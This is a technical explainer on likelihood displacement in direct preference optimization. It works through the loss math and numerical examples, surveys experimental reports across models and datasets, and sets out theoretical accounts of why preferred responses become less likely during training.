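# Likelihood displacement: why preferred responses become less likely during direct preference optimization

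## What does DPO train, and what does it mean for the chosen response to become less likely?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or another model has judged better. The aim is to make the model favour responses like the better one. During training, however, the model's probability for the better response often falls. The probability of the worse response falls further, so the gap between them widens and the training loss still improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

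Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function, computed on a fixed set of response pairs. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025 whose developers still used DPO or a variant of it, among them Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs can afford methods that can produce better ones.

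### How a response gets a probability

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a vector, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding vector, and the inner product of the two is a single number for that token, its logit. Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

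$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Probabilities always sum to one, so one token's probability can rise only if another's falls.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. For a response of ordinary length the product is very small, so people use its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. If a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of about 0.37, each token adds about −1 to the sum. The response then has a log-probability of about −100, or a probability of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

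Even a very natural response of a hundred tokens has a probability this low, because probability is spread over so many possible wordings. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities for the same reason, so comparing the same response at two points in training is safer than comparing two responses of different lengths.

### The loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of responses supplied as good examples. Preference data also include responses to avoid. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Developers may sample both responses from the model they are about to train (on-policy data) or take them from another source, such as a public dataset (off-policy data).

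DPO usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. Developers train one copy of this model and freeze another as the reference model, against which DPO measures change. If the preference pairs came from an SFT model they can access, Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference. Otherwise, they run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model.

The implicit reward of a response measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model on that response:

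$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \left[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β (beta) is a positive constant that the developer picks. The implicit reward is zero at the start, when the two copies are identical. It turns positive if the response becomes more likely and negative if the response becomes less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response, and the DPO loss for one pair is

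$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A large positive margin puts σ close to 1 and the loss close to 0. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. Lambert implements the loss in four lines of code, and its only inputs are beta and the summed log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each under both the trained model and the reference model.

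The margin is beta times the log-probability that the chosen response gains relative to the rejected one. A margin of 6 requires a relative gain of 60 units if beta is 0.1, but only 12 if beta is 0.5. A larger beta therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model. A beta of 0.1 is common; Razin and colleagues use it in all their DPO experiments and cite four earlier works that do the same.

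The DPO gradient (the direction in which a step moves the model's weights) has two parts. As Rafailov and colleagues describe, one raises the log-probability of the chosen response and the other lowers the log-probability of the rejected one. A common factor, σ(−m) for margin m, scales both parts, so pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly count for more. Each part has the described effect when taken alone, but both act on the same weights, and the part aimed at the rejected response can lower the chosen response's log-probability by more than the other part raises it.

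### A worked example

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that both responses in a pair start at a log-probability of −100. After some training the numbers look like this:

| Response | Before | After | Change | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −100 | −120 | −20 | −2 |
| Rejected | −100 | −180 | −80 | −8 |

The margin has risen from 0 to −2 − (−8) = 6, and the loss has fallen from −ln σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to −ln σ(6) ≈ 0.0025. The chosen response is now e²⁰ (about 485 million) times less likely than before, but anyone who watched only the loss would conclude that the model had learned this pair almost perfectly.

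If the response has 100 tokens and the fall is spread evenly over them, the probability of each token drops from about 0.37 to about 0.30, a much smaller change than the factor for the whole response.

Other outcomes would have produced the same loss, because the loss depends only on the relative shift of 60. The chosen response could have climbed to −40 while the rejected one stayed at −100, or stayed at −100 while the rejected one fell to −160. Lambert warns his students about this, and points to a DPO run on an Olmo model with one billion parameters, in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen responses can still drift down. At a margin of 6, the factor that scales the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.0025, so this pair has almost no further influence on the weights. The chosen response therefore stays near −120 unless training on other pairs moves it.

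### The definition of likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define the effect by comparing a model before and after training. Let θ_init and θ_fin be the model's parameters at those two points, and let D be the set of preference pairs. The first condition is that training worked in its own terms, that is, the preference loss over D is lower at the end than at the beginning. Likelihood displacement has then occurred for the dataset if

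$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower at the end of training than at the beginning. For a single pair in D, it has occurred if the log-probability of that pair's chosen response is lower at the end than at the beginning.

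The two versions can give different results. If the chosen responses in three pairs change by +5, +5 and −20, the average change is about −3.3, so there is displacement for the dataset even though two of the three responses became more likely. The condition on the loss excludes failed training runs. A model badly damaged by an excessive learning rate may well give lower probabilities to all sensible text, but that is a different problem from displacement.

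The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses together lose must go to other responses. For a single response with a log-probability of −100, this amount is negligible, but the shift can be much larger for individual tokens. If a response's log-probability falls, the model must assign a lower probability to the response's token in at least one position, and other tokens at that position gain what it loses. In the example, a fall from 0.37 to 0.30 frees about 0.07 at each of a hundred positions. Each token that gains probability leads to a different continuation.

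How much this matters depends on which continuations become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement for a pair benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite. If the chosen response is "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level", a shift towards "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C" is benign, but a shift towards "Water boils at 60 °C at sea level" is catastrophic. The two labels don't cover cases where the responses that gain are only a little worse. The log-probability of the chosen response doesn't show which kind of displacement has occurred, however far it falls, so somebody has to look at what the model writes instead. Catastrophic displacement has occurred in experiments, where some models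 that the same researchers trained to refuse unsafe requests ended up refusing fewer of them.

### Averages, rankings and quality

Training logs contain several numbers that look as if they measure displacement, and some of them fall, or fail to rise, for other reasons.

The average implicit reward can fall even when chosen responses have not become less likely. If training starts from the reference model, a negative implicit reward for a chosen response means displacement for that pair, but this does not carry over to averages over a wider set of responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) consider the average over responses sampled from the reference model. It equals −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. This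 average is therefore negative whenever the two models' distributions differ. Suppose the reference model gives two possible responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22, even though the first response became more likely. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the identity alone does not imply a fall for the chosen response. Averaging over both the chosen and rejected responses can mislead in the same way. For example, implicit rewards of +1 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one average −2.

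A wrong ranking is a separate failure. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, count a pair as correctly ranked if the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. A positive margin does not guarantee this, because the margin measures change from the reference model, which may have started with the wrong order. If the chosen response's log-probability rises from −150 to −145 and the rejected response's falls from −100 to −125, with beta at 0.1 as before, the margin is 3 and the loss is about 0.049. There is no displacement, but the rejected response is still e²⁰ times more likely than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking of a pair is corrected only once its loss falls to a threshold set by the reference model's initial error, which is about 0.0067 in this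 example. Training seldom lowers the loss that far. When they ran DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum.

A model often ranks the two responses correctly even when displacement has occurred. In the example that ends at −120 and −180, the chosen response has become less likely but is still more likely than the rejected one. Razin and colleagues report that the chosen response often remained the more likely one in their experiments too.

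Output quality concerns the text the model writes, which is hardly ever a response from the dataset. A response with a log-probability of −100 has almost no chance of being generated word for word, and the same is true at −120. Researchers commonly measure quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's output to a baseline's. Chen and colleagues tracked win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, alongside ranking accuracy while training the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. Both rose at first, but as the weights moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test data kept falling. Since measures on the preference pairs can improve while the output gets worse, they can presumably also worsen without harming the output. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following,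 where developers have used DPO and similar methods successfully.

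## When has the likelihood of chosen responses been seen to fall?

The earliest reports date from February 2024. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt comes with four responses rated by GPT-4. The likelihood of the best response fell continually during DPO training. They had expected it to rise and called the result counterintuitive, though they recognized that it didn't contradict the loss. They concluded that the model had moved towards responses that weren't in the training data, and they regarded such responses as unreliable.

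Pal and colleagues published *Smaug* in the same month. It introduced DPO-Positive, a method designed to prevent the fall by penalising the chosen response for dropping below its reference probability. In April, *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, cited *Smaug* and called the fall a well observed phenomenon. In June, *mDPO* (2024), which presents a method for models that take images as well as text, also reported seeing it often. Razin and colleagues cited six earlier papers for the observation when they named it likelihood displacement in October. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven, one of them from Nvidia. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still describes the fall as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

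Reports of a fall are much more common than measurements of its size. Many rely on a downward-sloping curve, and the vertical axis may show log-probability or implicit reward, which differ by a factor of beta. Razin and colleagues give numbers for an experiment with one prompt and one-token responses, in which the probability of the chosen token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. These are very large falls for a single token, but they can't be converted into a figure for responses of ordinary length.

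### Reddit summaries, with and without SFT

Rafailov and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that change a single condition, in this case whether SFT came before DPO. They trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with pairs of competing summaries, using the default settings of the original DPO code.

When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries declined, but the rejected ones declined further, so the margin grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero, and the average implicit reward showed no clear trend. The same contrast appeared with a related method, contrastive preference learning, on a robotics task of picking objects from a bin, where the implicit rewards fell after SFT and rose without it.

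DPO measures each run against its own starting model, and the two starting models differ, so the curves don't show that SFT is bad for the chosen response. Suppose a chosen summary has a log-probability of −130 under the pretrained model and −100 after SFT. DPO might then lower it to −110 in the run with SFT and raise it to −125 in the run without. Only the run with SFT would show displacement, but the chosen summary would still end up far more likely in that run than in the other.

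The pretrained model also has more to gain, because it hasn't been trained to write summaries in the style of the dataset, and DPO can teach some of that style through the chosen responses. If the model has already been through SFT on those same responses, it has probably made most of this gain before DPO starts. Rafailov and colleagues argue that, in theory, the likelihood of the chosen responses should then fall during DPO.

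SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found similar falls in their one-token experiments when they started from base models without SFT. The TL;DR comparison therefore supports only the weaker claim that SFT makes a fall more likely in some settings.

### Pairs kept out of training

A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses on the training pairs could be a side effect of fitting those pairs too closely. If so, the model's probabilities for other good responses might be unaffected. Checking this requires measuring the likelihood on pairs the model never trained on.

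*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, April 2024) reports opposite results for chosen responses in two DPO set-ups. The first used Pythia 1.4B and AlpacaFarm, a test bed that simulates human feedback. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from the model, and a reward model chose the better one in each pair. The held-out log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell throughout training. The second set-up took Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained it on UltraFeedback. There, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

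They also ran SFT on the chosen responses alone in both set-ups, and it raised the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses. On AlpacaFarm, the same model's log-probabilities for the same chosen responses rose without the negative gradient and fell with it, so a general failure to learn from those responses can't explain the fall.

Tajwar and colleagues believe the contrast between Pythia and Mistral comes from the response pairs. Their reasoning is that UltraFeedback often pairs a response from GPT-4 with one from a weaker model such as GPT-3.5, so the two differ more in meaning, and a model with enough capacity can raise the likelihood of one while lowering that of the other. But model size, dataset and the source of the responses all changed together, so their experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

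Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, give a reason to doubt that the dataset explains it. Their set-up closely resembled the Mistral one. They took Llama 3 8B after one epoch of SFT on UltraChat and trained it with DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷. They compared the log-probabilities of responses in the UltraFeedback test set before and after DPO.

Before DPO, most of the test responses, both chosen and rejected, were in a peak near the top of the range, where log-probability is close to zero. After DPO, that peak was much smaller. Other parts of the distribution grew, but only because the plot counts the responses at each log-probability, so those that left the peak had to appear elsewhere. The average log-probability of the chosen responses in the test set fell. Individual responses may still have become more likely, since comparing the two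 distributions doesn't show how any one response changed.

Yang and colleagues also report the perplexity of the chosen test responses. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower values mean more likely text. It was about 19.0 after DPO, or a probability of about 0.05 per token. A version of the loss that multiplied the rejected response's reward by 0.95 gave 4.5, or about 0.22 per token. Over a 100-token response, the log-probabilities differ by about 145.

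This comparison shows how sensitive the likelihood of chosen responses is to the weight on rejected ones, even for text outside the training set. It doesn't measure how far that likelihood fell, because it leaves out the SFT model.

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in likelihood to the similarity of the two responses in many UltraFeedback pairs. In one of their examples, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. The other group attributes a rise to dissimilar pairs in the same dataset. UltraFeedback surely contains both kinds, but its contents alone can't explain opposite results.

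### Rises that turn into falls

The chosen response often becomes more likely before it becomes less likely, so researchers may disagree partly because they stop training at different points. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes this pattern in a simplified model that treats a whole response roughly as one token. Early in training, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, both became less likely, and the probability shifted to responses in neither group.

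*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar curve for a real language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a set of probe examples, the log-probability of the chosen response rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. If the run had been stopped early, DPO would have appeared to work as intended.

The most detailed recent numbers come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of InternVL3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on about 320,000 pairs, with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Under ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, dropped markedly after about step 1,000 and ended near +2, while that of the rejected responses ended near −25.

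Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and write of a collapse in the probability of both responses, but it doesn't meet the definition of displacement that Razin and colleagues gave. Training started from the InternVL3 checkpoint. If that checkpoint was also the reference model, as is usual, an implicit reward of +2 at a beta of 0.1 puts the chosen responses 20 units of log-probability above their starting point. Their likelihood had fallen only from a peak reached during training. That fall may still be worth preventing, since the model lost much of what it had gained, but the term is now used whether the model ends below or above its starting point.

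*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses a much older text-only model, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. After training switches from SFT to DPO in these runs, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can fall even as the model gets better at separating them.

### What the runs have in common

| Source | Model | Preference data | Chosen response under DPO |
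|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, He and colleagues | 7B model | UltraFeedback | Fell continually |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Reddit TL;DR | Fell after SFT; stayed above its start without SFT |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | AlpacaFarm | Fell on held-out pairs |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | Rose on held-out pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | Fell on average on held-out pairs |
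| *Stable Preference Optimization* | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Probe examples | Rose slowly, then fell |
| Huang and colleagues | InternVL3 | Image and text pairs | Rose, then fell; ended above its start |
| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | Pythia 410M | Anthropic-HH | Could fall after SFT |

Neither model size nor dataset explains why the likelihood of chosen responses fell in some of these results and not in others. Both outcomes occur with models of seven or eight billion parameters, and both occur with UltraFeedback. The models range from 410 million to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear what happens in much larger ones. The rows also differ in several ways at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Controlled comparisons exist for only a few conditions, mostly in settings simpler than a normal training run.

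The number of prompts can affect whether chosen responses become less likely. Tajwar and colleagues varied it in a small synthetic problem, using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. They sampled both responses in each pair from the reference model. With few prompts, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, the chosen responses became less likely too, and the probability went to responses outside the dataset. They interpret this as an effect of limited capacity, where a model can satisfy a few pairs separately but the updates from many pairs interfere with each other. A small dataset does not always prevent the fall, since Razin and colleagues saw large falls after training on a single prompt.

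On-policy data doesn't reliably prevent the fall either. The AlpacaFarm responses came from the model that Tajwar and colleagues then trained, and the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. The UltraFeedback responses came from other models, and the likelihood of the chosen responses rose. That comparison is confounded, as above. *3D-Properties* makes a cleaner one, again in the simplified model, using all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. An on-policy rejected response starts out more likely, so its likelihood takes longer to collapse. Since that collapse can also lower the likelihood of the chosen response, on-policy data may delay the fall without preventing it.

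The evidence on training length comes from curves within single runs. They show that more training can turn a rise in the likelihood of chosen responses into a fall, but they don't separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of repeating the same pairs in another epoch. The curves are even harder to interpret when the learning rate decays over the run, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because equal numbers of steps then change the weights by different amounts.

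Beta, the learning rate and the length of SFT also vary from report to report, and the curves above don't isolate the effect of any of them. A larger beta should make log-probabilities rise or fall less, since it keeps the model closer to the reference model. Testing this requires plots of log-probability rather than reward, because two runs with identical reward curves but different betas can differ widely in how far the chosen response's log-probability has fallen.

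## Does the DPO objective require the fall or only permit it?

The DPO loss permits the chosen response to become less likely but doesn't require it. A model with only three possible responses is enough to show this. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5 and the rejected response 0.3. The remaining 0.2 goes to a third response that appears in no preference pair. Training could then produce either of these policies (a policy is a probability distribution over responses):

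| | Chosen | Rejected | Third | Chosen ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 10 |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 10 |

Policy A makes the chosen response more likely and policy B makes it less likely, but both have the same loss. Under each policy, the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, which is six times the ratio under the reference model. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × ln 6 ≈ 0.18, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.608.

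Many other policies share this loss. If the rejected response has probability t, the chosen one 10t and the third one 1 − 11t, the loss is the same for any t between 0 and 1/11, so the chosen response's probability can be anywhere between 0 and about 0.91. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this by counting equations. Training has to determine two probabilities, but the loss supplies only one equation, for their ratio. The paper also points out that the two probabilities can rise together only until they sum to one, but can fall together all the way to zero.

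Asadi and colleagues' argument uses soft labels, which treat each preference as slightly uncertain, so the loss is lowest at a finite ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain, and its loss keeps falling as this ratio grows. Asadi and colleagues think the difference matters little in practice, because developers usually stop training early, while the ratio is still finite.

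A second equation would remove the freedom. If the chosen and rejected responses had to keep their joint probability of 0.8, a ratio of ten would leave only one policy, with probabilities of about 0.727 for the chosen response, 0.073 for the rejected one and 0.2 for all others. Asadi and colleagues propose a method that adds a constraint of this general kind to the loss.

A policy that lowers the chosen response's probability can even have a lower loss than one that raises it. For example, a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.0003 and 0.9497 has cut the chosen response's probability by 90% and the rejected one's by 99.9%. The relative gain is therefore a factor of 100, and the loss is about 0.489, which is lower than policy A's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which the rejected response's probability goes to zero and training can minimise the loss whatever the probability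 of the chosen one.

### What cancels in the derivation of DPO

DPO has only one equation because of a step in its derivation. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

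$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \ln Z(x)$$

A response should become more likely if its reward exceeds β ln Z(x), and less likely if its reward is lower. DPO uses only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, so this threshold, which is the same for both, cancels. That makes DPO practical, because computing Z(x) would require summing over all possible responses, but it also removes the quantity that determines whether the chosen response should become more or less likely.

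Sometimes the chosen response's probability should fall. Suppose that beta is 1 and that the chosen, rejected and third responses in the example have rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The best policy then gives them probabilities of about 0.24, 0.05 and 0.71. The chosen response is better than the rejected one, but it loses more than half its probability because the third response is better than both. If the third response were nonsense, the chosen response's probability should rise. DPO can't distinguish these cases because the preference pair is the same in both.

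*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that in real data, the chosen response may be worse than what the model already writes, and DPO may then harm the model by making that response more likely.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the policies that minimise the DPO loss can also be independent of the reference model. This happens when a dataset has only two responses per prompt and a single label, as some public datasets do, because the preference then looks unanimous. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes, among other things, that preferences are uncertain, so that for any two responses, some people would prefer each one. The result holds for any value of beta, and for variants that replace the KL divergence in the derivation with another f-divergence.

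Trained models still resemble their reference models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints on training, such as early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity. They conclude that the connection with RLHF can't fully explain how well DPO works in practice. Likewise, if training stops long before it reaches a minimum, we can't tell from the set of minima whether the chosen response will have become more or less likely.

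### Likelihood underdetermination

Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this problem likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They also suggest why the drift tends to be downwards. After pretraining or SFT, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so a model that forgets some of its earlier training will probably give both a lower probability. Nothing in the loss brings them back up once the margin is large. Their explanation is a plausible conjecture about training, but it doesn't follow from the loss.

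Their main argument is that DPO could have avoided the problem, because the idealised version of its loss contains a term that controls absolute probabilities. In this version, the pairs come from a distribution that can produce every possible response, and p is the probability that people prefer the first response in a pair to the second. Let d be the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second. Since ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d) = d, the loss for the pair splits into two parts:

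$$-p\ln\sigma(d)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-d) \;=\; -\left(p-\tfrac12\right)d \;-\; \tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(d)+\ln\sigma(-d)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues call the first part the optimizer. It depends on people's preferences and favours the response they prefer more often. Averaged over all pairs, it scores each response by its probability of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative, minus one half. Responses with positive scores gain from it, and those with negative scores lose.

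The second part, the regularizer, doesn't depend on preferences. It is smallest when d is zero and grows as the two implicit rewards move apart in either direction. Over all possible pairs, it is smallest only if every response has the same implicit reward, which requires the trained model to equal the reference model because probabilities sum to one. The full regularizer therefore pulls every response towards its original probability.

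In practice, DPO computes both the optimizer and the regularizer on the labelled pairs alone. Only the optimizer needs labels, so the regularizer could also be computed on other responses. Restricting it to labelled pairs discards every comparison with those responses. According to Guo and colleagues, this restriction is the root cause of the underdetermination.

In the three-response example, policies A and B have the same regularizer on the labelled pair. They differ on the missing comparisons, which are the two pairs that include the third response. With beta at 1 and each pair counted equally, the regularizer on those two pairs exceeds its minimum by a total of 0.50 under policy A and 1.42 under policy B. The complete loss would therefore be lower under policy A, which makes the chosen response more likely.

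Guo and colleagues prove that under the best policy for the complete loss, if one exists, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses to a given prompt change by the same factor, C. Responses with positive scores change by a larger factor than C, and responses with negative scores by a smaller one. Since C can be below 1, a chosen response could in principle have a factor larger than C and still become less likely. With only one pair per prompt, this can't happen, because the chosen response has the largest factor, and if that factor were below 1, the probabilities would no longer sum to one. With several pairs per prompt, only the response with the largest factor is guaranteed not to become less likely. The proof also assumes that the distribution for each prompt can be set independently, whereas in a real network all prompts share the same weights.

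### A loss with the missing term restored

Nobody can compute the full regularizer for a language model, because there are too many possible responses. Guo and colleagues' method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), treats all the unlabelled responses to a prompt as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so computing it takes almost no work. With one pair per prompt, the problem has the same form as the three-response example.

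The coefficient alpha sets the strength of the regularizer. If alpha is too small, the loss may have no minimum, because the model can keep lowering it by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. At one value of alpha that guarantees a minimum, PRO is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons between the labelled responses and the hyper response, all scored as ties.

With the hyper response, the loss controls the total probability of the unlabelled responses but not how they share it. This may matter more than Guo and colleagues suggest. They consider it a minor problem because nearly all of these responses start out extremely unlikely. But if the chosen and rejected responses both have log-probabilities around −100, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training. The ties then pull the two labelled responses towards their original probabilities,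 but probability could move from a good unlabelled response to a bad one without changing the loss. PRO can therefore keep the chosen response's probability from falling without controlling what the model writes.

In the experiments, PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses. The experiments also compared the outputs of Pythia 6.9B trained on Anthropic-HH with beta at 0.1. Under DPO, responses became much longer as training went on, and the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses dropped substantially. Under PRO, response length and win rate both stayed close to their early values.

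Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length to underdetermination, but their results with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) suggest that longer responses can have other causes. KTO learns from single responses marked as desired or undesired, so they expected it to avoid the problem. Under KTO, the average length still rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate fell by 6.64%.

Mistral 7B was also trained on UltraFeedback, with beta tuned separately for each method. The largest difference was on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, where the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.02 and DPO scored 19.22. PRO also scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, by 6.06 to 5.52 on a ten-point scale. DPO was ahead by about half a point or less on the science questions in ARC and in the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. These results suggest that restoring the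 regularizer does no harm and sometimes helps, but they don't show that the chosen response's higher likelihood caused the gains.

The regularizer had a much clearer effect when the researchers discarded 99% of the desired responses in Anthropic-HH, so that the model learned almost entirely from responses to avoid. With the beta values that had worked best on the full dataset, the single-response version of PRO had a win rate of only 5.57%, and KTO had 22.56%. Both models wrote many repeated and meaningless tokens. Multiplying beta by ten or a hundred didn't solve the problem, but raising alpha from 2.5 to 17.5 brought PRO's win rate to 57.21%, higher than its 53.37% with the full dataset.

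### The argument that likelihoods should fall

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the likelihood of chosen responses should decrease during DPO. Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With the prompt omitted for brevity, the identity for the average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model takes two lines:

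$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(y)\big] = \beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$$= -\beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can't be positive. But the average can be negative even when the chosen response becomes more likely, as it does under policy A.

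If developers create the reference model by running SFT on the chosen responses, and SFT fits them perfectly, samples from the reference model have the same distribution as the chosen responses. The average implicit reward of the chosen responses then equals −β times the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, so it must fall as soon as the policy's distribution changes.

SFT maximises the average log-probability of the chosen responses, so any later training that changed the model's distribution would lower that average, whether or not it used the DPO loss. The fall would then be a consequence of where training starts. Rafailov and colleagues think it could still cause overfitting, because it means that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of responses outside it.

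### How well the premises hold

The argument is valid if SFT has fitted the chosen responses perfectly. To see what happens otherwise, let q be the distribution of chosen responses. The same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\hat r(y)\big] = \beta\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\Big]$$

The first term measures how far the reference model is from the chosen responses, and the second measures how far the trained model is from them. If DPO brings the model closer, the chosen responses become more likely on average. A perfect SFT run makes the first term zero, and the formula reduces to the one in *From r to Q*. The worse the SFT fit, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses can rise. This is consistent with the TL;DR runs, where the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell when DPO followed SFT but stayed above zero without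 SFT.

Many training runs are far from the perfect case. When developers run SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback, the reference model has never trained on the chosen responses. The argument then implies neither a rise nor a fall, and both have occurred in experiments with that combination.

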